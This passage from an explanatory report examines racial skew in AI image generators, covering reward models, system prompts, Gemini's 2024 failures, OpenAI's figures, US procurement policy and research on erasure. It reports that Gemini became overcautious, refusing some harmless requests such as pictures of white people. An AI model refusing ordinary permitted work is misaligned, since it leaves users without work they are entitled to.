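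CLIP can also influence a picture through other methods. Balestri reports Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that generators guided by CLIP could lighten the skin of a Black person in a starting picture when the prompt named a national identity.

### A preference for attractive faces

Reward models might favour White faces as a side effect of another preference. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) proposed in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that attractiveness is the main bias in how people and reward models judge faces.

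In the first test, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by fidelity or quality, others by aesthetic preference. They then rated how attractive each face was. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they considered more attractive higher, even when they were judging fidelity. The tendency was stronger among those ranking by aesthetic preference. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

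The team then edited portraits of celebrities, changing one of 40 traits at a time, and checked how the scores changed. Of the 40 traits, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from PickScore, MPS and two versions of HPS, between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when the team replaced a generic caption with a detailed one.

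A bias towards attractive faces could explain part of the skew towards White faces, but not all of it. Alvero and colleagues found that software rated generated White faces as more attractive than Black ones, so a reward model that favours the faces such software rates highly might favour White faces too. But ImageReward, which had the weakest bias towards attractiveness of the five models, still turned 76.1% of the non-White faces White in Abdel Magid's experiment. CLIP, which hadn't learned from human preferences, turned 36.2% of them White.

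Mannering and colleagues also used reward models to retrain generators, which could change the generators' priors. One was a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces that, like StyleGAN, takes no prompt. They retrained it with PickScore for three rounds and compared 1,000 faces generated from the same starting noise before and after. Faces became younger and more feminine, and many that weren't White became White. This is the most direct evidence here that preference training can shift a generator's default race, but it comes from a small model with an unusual training set, and the paper's text gives no overall percentage.

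A different test shows that a White default can exist before this kind of optimisation begins. The team generated 300 faces with PixArt-α from prompts for "a photo of a face", with or without the word "attractive" or "unattractive", and their software labelled all of them White. Optimising the noise with HPS then changed the gender of 64 faces, 61 of them from male to female, but it couldn't make the racial mix any more White because every face already had that label. That default could have come from PixArt-α's training pictures, their captions or an earlier use of quality scores.

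Optimisation could also override the prompt. When the team asked PixArt-α for "an unattractive face", the results averaged 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation with HPS, the average was 0.87, although HPS is supposed to reward pictures that match their prompts.

The bias can be partly corrected. Mannering and colleagues learned a correction that adjusts each score according to the face's estimated attractiveness. In one test with HPS, it reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer could try the same with race, but would need software to label the race of each face, and such labels contain errors.

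### What this suggests about commercial generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers can download and alter. Google and OpenAI don't publish the training pictures, captions or reward models behind the generators in Balestri's audit, so any account of how those models came to draw White people is an inference.

The large commercial developers probably use both web pictures and preference training. Web pictures are the obvious source of training data at the scale they need, and preference training is common. When Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026, they found that at least 10 had undergone preference training, 3 hadn't, and the documentation for the other 5 was unclear.

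Reward models could also explain the differences between the two commercial models. Gemini drew mostly young women and GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men, but both drew White people. In the open models, HPS and PickScore pushed faces towards young women, while ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men. HPS and ImageReward nevertheless shifted race in the same direction. Two companies that used different reward models could therefore end up with opposite defaults for gender and the same default for race. This is only a plausible explanation, because different training pictures could have had the same result.

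Preference training doesn't always lead to a White default. Qwen-Image is one of the 10 models on Mannering's list, and raters in Sufian and colleagues' audit saw mostly East Asian faces in its pictures. The default probably depends on what the model learned before that training and on whose preferences the developers collected.

Outside auditors can't separate the effects of training pictures, preference scores and hidden prompt instructions in a commercial model. The companies could do this fairly easily by giving the same neutral prompt to copies of the model saved before and after preference training, then comparing the portraits.

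## Instructions added to the prompt, and Gemini's images of 2024

In many image products, a language model processes the user's words before the generator produces an image. The language model follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer wrote and the user usually can't see. A developer can edit these instructions in minutes without retraining anything, so they are the easiest place to try to widen the racial mix in a generator's portraits. They can also shift the mix unintentionally.

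### From the user's words to the generator

Some systems rewrite the request. When ChatGPT produced pictures with DALL·E 3, for example, it expanded the user's few words into a longer description, and DALL·E 3 drew that. Other systems produce no new text. Their language model processes the request and the system prompt together and passes its internal representation, a list of numbers, to the generator. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the process as

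e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's request, s is the system prompt, and e is the representation that the language model makes from them. The generator g turns e and the random starting noise ε into the picture x. Changing s changes e, so it may change who appears in the picture even if u stays the same.

Park and colleagues published the default system prompts of four open generators, and none of them specifies a race or gender. Qwen-Image's is a single sentence about describing the colour, shape, texture and position of the things in the picture. SANA 1.5's is a longer set of instructions for the language model to add vivid detail to simple requests. It mentions human variety only in an example about a busy street, which includes "a diverse crowd of people in colorful clothing". If prompts like these affect the racial mix, they probably do so through associations the language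 model already has.

### Does the language model make the skew worse?

The team tested eight generators, four in which a language model interprets the request and four with simpler text encoders. They started with 256 job titles, such as "a botanist", and wrote three more versions of each. One added a trait ("an Asian botanist"), another added a trait and an activity, and the last was a long description written by a language model. Each generator made ten pictures for each of the 1,024 prompts, or 10,240 pictures per generator. An AI model then labelled the people by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

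The bias score measures the distance from equal shares, from 0 for a perfectly even mix to 1 for a single group. It leaves out any trait that the prompt named. On average, the generators with a language model scored higher. The team repeated the labelling for six of the generators with two other AI models, and the average scores were:

| Generator | Language model interprets the request | Labels from InternVL3 | Labels from GPT-4o |
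|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The gap is modest, and FLUX.1 Kontext scores higher than SANA 1.5 with GPT-4o's labels. The generators also differ in their training images, captions and preference training, any of which could explain the gap.

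A better test keeps the generator the same and changes only the system prompt. Park and colleagues did this with two generators, and the scores for ethnicity alone were:

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.826 | 0.828 |
| None | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| Written afresh for each request | 0.741 | 0.709 |

A generator would score about 0.83 if one of the seven ethnic groups made up 85% of its pictures and the other six were equally common. With a mix like that, removing the system prompt would lower the largest group's share from 85% to 83% or 84%. The system prompt therefore accounts for only a small part of the skew in these two generators.

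Park and colleagues describe the influence of system prompts as strong, mainly because of a test of the language model's representation of a request before image generation began. When the model turned this representation back into words, requests that named only a job often came back with gendered words. There were far fewer of these without the system prompt. The decoded text also contained words for age and ethnicity.

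The traits in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, but the team didn't correct this figure for chance. If three-quarters of the texts and three-quarters of the pictures described men, they would match 62.5% of the time by chance. The change in the text is real, but it is weak evidence about the pictures.

In Qwen-Image, longer prompts had a much larger effect than the system prompt. Using InternVL3's labels, its ethnicity score was 0.725 for bare job titles and 0.939 for long descriptions, which is like one group growing from 76% of the pictures to 95%. The sample descriptions in the paper add genders and ages, such as "a professional woman in her late 40s" for a home health aide, but they don't name a race. The added details about clothes, lighting and setting may have left less room for the pictures to differ. With the long descriptions, Qwen-Image's pictures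 became more alike on both of the team's general measures of variety. SANA's became more alike on only one, and its ethnicity score rose only from 0.773 to 0.827.

Naming one trait in a prompt also made the others less varied. The prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced images of White women with blonde hair. When prompts named a trait other than ethnicity, the ethnicity score rose by about 0.1 in both generators.

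### Asking for diversity

Developers can also use instructions to widen the mix on purpose. Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, produced the lowest scores in their tests. The language model identifies stereotypes a request might evoke, then writes a new system prompt for that request without changing any trait the user specified. By the conversion above, this would lower the largest group's share to between 75% and 78%, which is still far from an even mix.

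Simpler instructions did worse. When the language model wrote a fairness instruction without seeing the request, the average bias score for prompts that gave only a job title rose from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. Rewriting the user's request instead of the system prompt made little difference. One rewrite changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which adds variety only to the settings.

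Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested an instruction that any user could add. They asked five generators for people in five jobs, ten pictures at a time, with and without a request to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". At least two people labelled each picture as Asian, Black or White, and the team left the few other faces out of the percentages. Some of the results were:

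| Generator and job | Plain prompt (Asian/Black/White) | With the diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 30/0/70 | 33/33/33 |
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 80/10/10 | 40/20/40 |
| DALL·E 3, software engineer | 90/10/0 | 100/0/0 |
| Imagen 4, CEO | 0/0/100 | 89/11/0 |
| Grok 2, nurse | 30/0/70 | 30/70/0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, teacher | 0/0/100 | 100/0/0 |

Batches of ten are too small to measure a share precisely, but chance can't explain a change from all White to all Asian. In 6 of the 25 combinations of generator and job, a White majority disappeared completely. Raza and colleagues call this overcorrection.

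The wording of the instruction may be part of the cause. The team's sample code requests one picture at a time, so the generator couldn't balance the batch without access to the other nine. If a generator associates the word "diversity" with people who aren't White, it can draw such a person every time, and the batch will be as uniform as before. Systems that plan several pictures together could avoid this. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can produce several images from one prompt.

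Another solution is to make the random choice outside the language model. Software picks a group r with probability q(r) and adds it to the prompt, so the mix of groups in the pictures matches q as closely as the image generator follows instructions. Someone still has to choose q and decide which requests should get a random group. Google's Gemini failed publicly on the second decision in 2024.

### Gemini in February 2024

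In early February 2024, Google used its Imagen 2 model to add image generation, including pictures of people, to its Gemini app, formerly called Bard. Within weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google had paused the feature by 22 February and that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

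The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. Because Gemini had users all over the world, the company wanted it to show a range of people when someone asked for images such as football players or a person walking a dog.

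Raghavan identified two faults. Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting, which explains the Vikings. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. This could explain why some users couldn't get pictures of white people.

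Raghavan said that Google had intended neither result and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. His post didn't specify whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both. His account fits either method, since both can lead a system to vary people's race even when it shouldn't.

Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people while it worked on the problem, then restored the feature about six months later, in late August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google announced early access for paying customers, starting in English. It cited technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

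By January 2026, a later Google model had nearly the opposite problem. In Balestri's audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew White people in 95.9% of its portraits and no Black people. The portraits were much less varied than the range of people Raghavan said users would want when they hadn't specified whom to show.

The evidence doesn't establish that Google removed its diversity measures after the scandal and exposed the model's default behavior. Balestri tested a different model and accessed it through a developer platform, while users in 2024 had the Gemini app, which may add other instructions. Google could settle the question by publishing the instructions it used at each point.

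### OpenAI's figures

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 meant to make its images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company didn't explain the method, but some users concluded that it was adding words to their prompts, because when they asked for a person holding a sign, words such as "black" or "female" sometimes appeared on it. With DALL·E 3 in 2023, ChatGPT began writing the prompts, so OpenAI could put guidance about how to depict people in ChatGPT's instructions.

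Those steps didn't lead to a balanced mix. In March 2025, OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with the new image generator in GPT-4o, using prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers. The racial shares, in percent, were:

| Prompts and model | White | Black | East Asian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Indian | Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
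| Individuals, DALL·E 3 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Individuals, GPT-4o | 67 | 19 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Groups, DALL·E 3 | 81 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups, GPT-4o | 64 | 21 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

White people make up a much smaller share of GPT-4o's portraits, but most of the gain went to Black people. Among individuals, the Black share rose by 19 percentage points, while the East Asian share fell and the Southeast Asian share remained at zero.

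OpenAI prefers two other measures. For one, it generated 20 pictures per prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced people of more than one race. For prompts about individuals, this share rose from 52% with DALL·E 3 to 85% with GPT-4o. This test is easy to pass, because 19 White people and one Black person are enough.

The other measure is Shannon entropy, which is 0 for a single group and 1 for equal shares. With K groups, it is

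H = −Σ p(r) ln p(r) / ln K

For individuals, the racial entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.36. These numbers are hard to interpret, because very different mixes can have the same entropy. With seven groups, a generator would score about 0.36 if it drew one group 85% of the time and the others 2.5% each, or if it drew only two groups, each half the time.

The reported 0.36 is also lower than the 0.53 that the formula gives for GPT-4o's overall shares, probably because OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. Batches of 20 miss some rare groups, which lowers the score a little, but the gap also suggests that different prompts had different racial defaults. If so, a user who repeats one prompt would see less variety than the overall shares imply.

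Another reason to be careful with these figures is that results differ widely between teams. When Raza and colleagues used plain prompts with DALL·E 3, 60% to 100% of the people were Asian, depending on the job, whereas OpenAI found that 90% were White. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The two teams used different prompts and labelling methods, and possibly different instructions from ChatGPT, but neither published enough to identify the cause.

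OpenAI also tested for the error that had embarrassed Google. It used prompts that imply a particular group, such as "the founding fathers", and checked how often the people looked as expected. GPT-4o scored 97% and DALL·E 3 scored 92%, though GPT-4o also drew a wider range of people for open prompts. A developer can therefore increase variety without causing more historical errors, at least in cases as clear as these.

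OpenAI planned to improve the mix further by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. Outsiders can't follow its progress, because its 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no data on race or gender. The cards mainly cover how well the company's safeguards prevent sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures.

### Which mix would be right?

Google and OpenAI agree that a generator should depict any race the user specifies, and that it should be historically accurate when the user asks for a specific, well-documented group. The dispute is mostly about open requests such as "a person" or "a doctor", for which people have proposed several reference mixes.

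Equal shares make small groups more visible. Suppose an app returns four pictures at a time and divides people into seven groups. With equal shares, any user has a 46% chance of seeing at least one person from their own group. If the app instead matched a country where that group makes up 5% of the population, the chance would be 19%. Equal shares also require no population data. Park and colleagues use them as a simple reference, but acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context and remains an open question. The main objection is that equal shares don't describe any real population, so they could mislead someone who wants to know what a country's doctors look like.

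The world's population is a natural benchmark for a product with users everywhere. If the system has no information about who is asking or why, a random human being is a reasonable answer to "a person". OpenAI stated this aim for DALL·E 2, and Raghavan's argument about a worldwide audience supports a similar aim. But few people use pictures for a worldwide audience. A village school in Poland and one in Ghana would both get pictures mostly of people who don't look like the local population.

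A national mix suits schools, newspapers and public agencies, which serve a particular population. It also lets auditors check images against a census, as Mucher and colleagues did. However, their legal argument against demographic targets would make it risky for a US public body to demand one. One drawback is that some census figures for jobs reflect exclusion. Another is that most prompts don't name a country, so a global product would have to guess which census to use.

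OpenAI's eventual goal is to make open requests "more localized to any one user's particular location". People leave out what their listeners can infer, and someone in Seoul who asks for a family at breakfast probably expects a Korean family. A local default saves that user from specifying it. However, the user's location is only a rough guide to the picture's purpose, since the person in Seoul may be illustrating a book about Brazil. A strong local default would also leave out minorities in each country, just as a White default leaves out most of the world.

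Historical accuracy should take priority where it applies. People use pictures to learn what the past looked like, and a picture of Black Nazi soldiers could mislead a child. But no historical fact determines what "a person" looks like. Accurate historical scenes can also include more than one group. The Roman army, for example, recruited across three continents. OpenAI's test can't detect whether a system makes such scenes too uniform, because it uses prompts for which the company considers any variation an error.

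These references conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different requests. A system could follow the user's explicit description first, then any historical or geographic facts the prompt implies, and then what it knows about the user's purpose. It would need a general-purpose mix only for what remains open. Either equal shares or shares matching the world's population would give users a wide range of people there, and the case for having a range is stronger than the case for choosing one mix over the other.

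### The US order on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures influenced US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which restricts the language models federal agencies may buy. The order gives as one reason that a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

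The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and to put historical accuracy and objectivity first. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an example of what it opposes.

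The strongest argument for the order is that a hidden instruction can change what users get without their knowledge, and that a government should be able to rely on the accuracy of what it buys. The Gemini pictures are a fair example of that problem.

The neutrality principle treats deliberate and accidental skews differently. An instruction to show a range of people could count as an ideological judgment, while a model that draws almost only White people because of its training pictures would probably pass, since nobody built in that result on purpose. Developers can still keep such an instruction, because the order lets them satisfy the principle by disclosing their system prompts or similar documents.

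The order hardly applies to image generators directly, despite its examples. It defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", and leaves the White House budget office to explain when agencies should extend the principles to other AI. The office's director, Vought (2025), did so that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies buying image tools must use the guidance to decide what documents to request, but only "where practicable". For language models, they had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

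The order is still in force, but agencies are applying it differently. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on the two principles and told them compliance was mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, took a less strict approach. In August 2026 a coalition of civil liberties groups had objected to its draft contract clause. The draft didn't define terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" but let the government judge compliance with its own tests, according to EPIC (2026), one of the groups. The coalition feared that an administration could use this freedom to push developers towards its own politics.

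*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The clause also no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government can still test a model for bias and unrequested ideological content, so part of the coalition's objection still applies.

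The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It could therefore apply to an image generator inside a chatbot but not to one that an agency buys separately.

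## Erasure, and what skewed portraits do to viewers

Google's and OpenAI's efforts to widen the racial mix make sense only if it matters who appears in a portrait of no specific person. Many critics think it does. They say that a generator that almost never draws a group "erases" it, by which they may mean that leaving the group out is disrespectful, that it changes how viewers see the group, or both.

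### From television to image generators

The idea of erasure comes from research on television. George Gerbner and Larry Gross wrote in 1976 that appearing in the fictional world signifies social existence, and that absence means "symbolic annihilation". They also thought heavy viewers would come to imagine society as more like the one on screen. In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied the phrase to women, who were about half the US population but a minority of television characters. She argued that television also symbolically annihilated women when it condemned or trivialised the ones it did show.

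Newer work gives these problems separate names. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, describe four representational harms. They wrote about image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs, but each harm has a counterpart in generated portraits or in the audits of them:

| Harm | What it does to a group | Example from image tagging | Counterpart in portraits |
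|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Repeats an over-general belief about its members | Tagging female doctors as nurses | No White faces for "terrorist" |
| Demeaning | Suggests that its members deserve less respect | Using the tag "beautiful" less often for one group | Less attractive faces when the prompt names one group |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise its members, or things central to their identity | Leaving the tag "person" off people in hijabs | No Black faces in 1,600 pictures of people in general |
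| Reifying | Treats a social category as a natural fact | Sorting everyone into two genders by appearance | Sorting generated faces into six races |

According to Katzman and colleagues, all four harms help keep some groups in a lower position in society. Erasing does so by implying that members of a group aren't worthy of recognition.

The comparison between tagging and generating isn't perfect. Software that leaves the tag "person" off a photograph of a woman in a hijab has made a mistake about her. A single picture of a White man is a correct response to the prompt "a person", so the charge of erasure against a generator applies only to the pattern across many pictures.

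A better match is another of their examples, a system that tags dishes from richer countries by name but dishes from poorer ones only as "food". Every tag is true, and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

A model can erase and stereotype the same group. Asian people appear in about 3% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion XL produces for "a photo of a person". AlDahoul and colleagues also generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions, and their software labelled 92% of the sushi chefs as Asian. It found no Asian faces among the journalists, firefighters, geologists, janitors, garbage collectors, salespeople or TV presenters. The software recognised Asian faces more reliably than those of any other group, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain why it found none.

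A generator can also leave out people with a particular combination of traits. For example, it might draw Black people and women but hardly ever draw Black women.

### One group as the unspoken default

Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, argues that critics have paid too little attention to the group that does appear. While a stereotype portrays some people negatively, a default uses one group to represent people in general and includes everyone else only when there is a special reason. Sociologists call this exnomination, because the dominant group goes unnamed. Captions that mention race mainly for people who aren't White follow the same pattern.

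Ferreira tested the idea with ChatGPT-4o, which at the time drew pictures with DALL·E 3. The language model first wrote short stories about a pastor, a judge, a poet or a rapper, without any demographic details, and then illustrated them with a total of 80 pictures. The main character was White in 72 of them, including all 20 pastors and all 20 judges. People who weren't White appeared in the background of 25 pictures.

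Only one of the 20 poets wasn't White, and that poet was performing at a "cultural festival", apparently with a group of Indian musicians and dancers. The poets writing in cafés or giving radio interviews were all White. According to Ferreira, the system draws someone from another group when it associates the setting with that group, but not in ordinary scenes.

The courtroom pictures show a limit of the usual advice to avoid stereotypes. Both the judges and the people they were judging were White, so the pictures avoided the stereotype of a White court sentencing Black defendants, but only by leaving Black people out almost entirely. Ferreira considers this swapping one problem for another.

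The study is weak evidence. Ferreira labelled all 80 pictures alone, and the point about the festival depends on a single image. ChatGPT also rewrote each story before drawing it, which may have introduced some of the skew. Balestri's audit is much better evidence that such a default exists. Ferreira's contribution is to explain why a default could be objectionable even when nothing is wrong with any single picture.

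The argument doesn't settle whether every default is equally bad. Katzman and colleagues tie representational harm to existing hierarchies, so for them it matters which group is missing and how society already treats it. A simpler view is that anyone should be able to stand for "a person", whatever their group's position. A generator that draws only White people for American users is wrong on both views. The two views could differ on one that drew only Black people for the same users, since that wouldn't reinforce an existing hierarchy but would still leave most people out.

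### Wrongs and harms

The word "erasure" can refer to two claims. One is that a group's near-absence from AI-generated portraits wrongs its members, regardless of the effects. The other is that this near-absence harms them by changing what viewers believe or how members of the group see themselves.

In philosophy, to harm someone usually means to make them worse off, and to wrong them means to violate their rights. A burglar who breaks into a house and leaves without taking or damaging anything has wronged the owner but may not have harmed them. A shop that wins customers from a rival by selling better bread harms the rival without wronging them. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, say that research on algorithms tends to conflate the two. The distinction matters for skewed portraits because an experiment could refute the claim that they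 harm people, but not the claim that they wrong people.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes what a text-generating system does from the real-world effect of what it does, and defines representational harm as the effect. The distinction comes from speech act theory, which separates what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or insulting, from the effect on listeners. If the same definition applies to pictures, a group's near-absence from generated portraits is not itself a harm, and critics have to show how it affects people.

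How easy it is to show that skewed portraits harm viewers depends on which effects count as harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, want to include changes in people's thoughts and feelings as well as their behaviour. Suppose a woman asks for 20 portraits of a person, sees nobody who looks like her, and feels left out. Under their broader definition, she has been harmed even if her behaviour doesn't change.

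The claim that skewed portraits wrong people requires a reason to think that someone has treated them badly, but not evidence that the portraits affect viewers. If a museum commissioned a mural called "Humanity" and the artist painted only White people, visitors could reasonably object without first proving that the mural had changed anyone's beliefs. A company that sells a general-purpose image generator is in a somewhat similar position if the generator nearly always responds to "a person" with someone White.

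The comparison is weaker in two ways. The museum's visitors see the whole mural, while a user sees only a few of the generator's pictures. The artist also chose whom to paint, whereas a generator's default can result from captions and preference scores that nobody intended as a policy on race. A developer that didn't know about the pattern is hard to accuse of disrespect.

The large companies can no longer use that defence. Researchers have published audits of this pattern for years, and OpenAI has measured it in its own models. If a developer knows that its generator shows almost only one group by default, and could widen that range without creating worse problems such as Gemini's Vikings, it is responsible for leaving the default in place. So it is plausible that the skew wrongs people, though the wrong in any single portrait is slight. The claim is much stronger when other groups are nearly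 absent than when White people are merely the majority, because a generator whose portraits are 60% White still regularly shows other people as examples of a person.

### Objections

Users can ask for a picture of a Black person, whereas television viewers couldn't change the cast. This makes the default less of a burden for anyone who knows which picture they want. But White users rarely have to add anything to get someone who looks like them, while others have to name their race each time. Park and colleagues also found that naming one trait can make the other traits less varied.

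The option to specify race also helps only if someone thinks to use it. Many people who see a generated picture on a website or in a presentation did not write the prompt, and those who did may just pick from the pictures they get. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five experiments with 2,994 US adults, who were more likely to choose stereotyped pictures when more of the options were stereotyped. Telling people about the stereotypes could lead them to correct their choices, but only for stereotypes they considered harmful. A portrait of a White person looks harmless on its own, so a warning about the default might have little effect.

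Another objection is that a generated portrait excludes no real person, because nobody competed to be in it. Katzman and colleagues accept this in a sense, since they say representational harms concern a group's standing rather than specific individuals. This answers the objection, but critics then need evidence that the pictures lower a group's standing or keep it low.

Defenders of a White default can also point out that White people are the majority in many countries. Ferreira replies that a generic scene has no correct racial mix to copy. A technology conference in Silicon Valley and one in Nairobi would look different, and the words "a technology conference" don't specify either. A critic of erasure doesn't have to settle the separate dispute over which mix to use instead.

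If one group makes up most of a population, that can justify showing it in most pictures, but not leaving everyone else out. If Black people made up 2% of a country, a generator that matched its population would draw about 32 Black people in 1,600 pictures, but Balestri's software found none in the 1,600 that Gemini made.

Some researchers object that counting faces misses how the pictures portray people. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* separates bias in who appears from bias in how they appear. Tuchman's work on television already implied this distinction, since a programme can include women and still trivialise them.

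This is a good reason to go beyond counting, but the counts are still useful. An auditor can't study how a generator portrays Black people in general portraits if there are none to look at. Katzman and colleagues argue more broadly that no single measurement captures any of the four harms. They also warn that fixing one can worsen another. For instance, treating two groups identically may remove a stereotype, but it can also hide how belonging to a group shapes people's lives, which they consider a form of erasure.

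### What experiments on viewers have found

Three teams have tested whether generated faces change what people think: AlDahoul and colleagues, Glickman and Sharot (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024), and Sim, Brigham and colleagues (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, 2025). They all used portraits of people in particular jobs, except in two of AlDahoul's studies, which used portraits of Middle Eastern people. None tested what happens when a group is nearly absent from pictures of people in general.

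| Experiment | Participants | Pictures | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues, study of race | US residents, including a comparison group of 135 | Six chefs, dietitians or journalists | Estimated percentage of White people in the job | Straight after the pictures |
| Glickman and Sharot | 100 people | Financial managers, shown three at a time | Which of six people is most likely to be a financial manager | Straight after the pictures |
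| Sim and colleagues | 1,881 US residents in three studies | Four pictures for each of 12 jobs | Speed of linking men with brilliance | Straight after; some people took the test again about ten weeks later |

#### Estimates of who does a job

AlDahoul's study of race comes closest to testing erasure, because some participants saw pictures of six people in the same job, such as journalists, who were all White. Others saw one person from each of six racial groups. Both groups noted the age, gender and race of each person, then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are White. A comparison group gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

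People who saw the mixed set gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures, but the all-White set made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether the team said the pictures came from AI or an artist. The paper shows the size of the differences only in a chart.

In the one experiment where whole racial groups were missing from the pictures, their absence had no detectable effect on beliefs. It may have had a small effect, since the team chose its sample size to detect a medium-sized one.

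A more interesting explanation is that the all-White pictures didn't surprise anyone. Suppose a viewer already thinks that 75% of journalists are White and treats the six pictures as a random sample. The probability of seeing six White people is

0.75⁶ ≈ 18%,

while the probability of seeing exactly one is

6 × 0.75 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.4%.

The mixed set therefore gives this viewer a much stronger reason to change their estimate. If real viewers respond similarly, a White default may do little to strengthen their belief that most people in a job are White, but it may keep them from seeing pictures that would have weakened it. An experiment that tests only for an increase in bias would not detect this effect.

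The results for the mixed set also need some caution. Asking for the race of each person drew attention to something that people scrolling past a picture might ignore. The team also counted a lower estimate as less biased, though it can be less accurate. Only one person in the mixed set was White, a much smaller share than in many US professions.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran three more studies with the same design, and this time the unvaried pictures did change viewers' estimates. Seeing six pictures of men in a job such as accountant raised estimates of the percentage of men in that job. Six pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men raised estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and six of Middle Eastern women with covered heads raised estimates of how many cover their heads. More varied pictures lowered the estimates in all three studies. The two studies of Middle Eastern people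 tested stereotyping rather than absence, since every picture showed someone from the group. The four studies provide clearer evidence that pictures can strengthen a stereotype than that a racial group's absence changes beliefs about it.

#### Choosing a financial manager

Glickman and Sharot gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A color photo of a financial manager", and 85% of the pictures it produced showed White men. They showed participants photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and asked them to click on the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants did this 100 times with different photographs. About half then looked at the generated pictures, in sets of three shown for 1.5 seconds each, while the rest looked at abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task.

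| Choice | Before the generated managers | After |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% |

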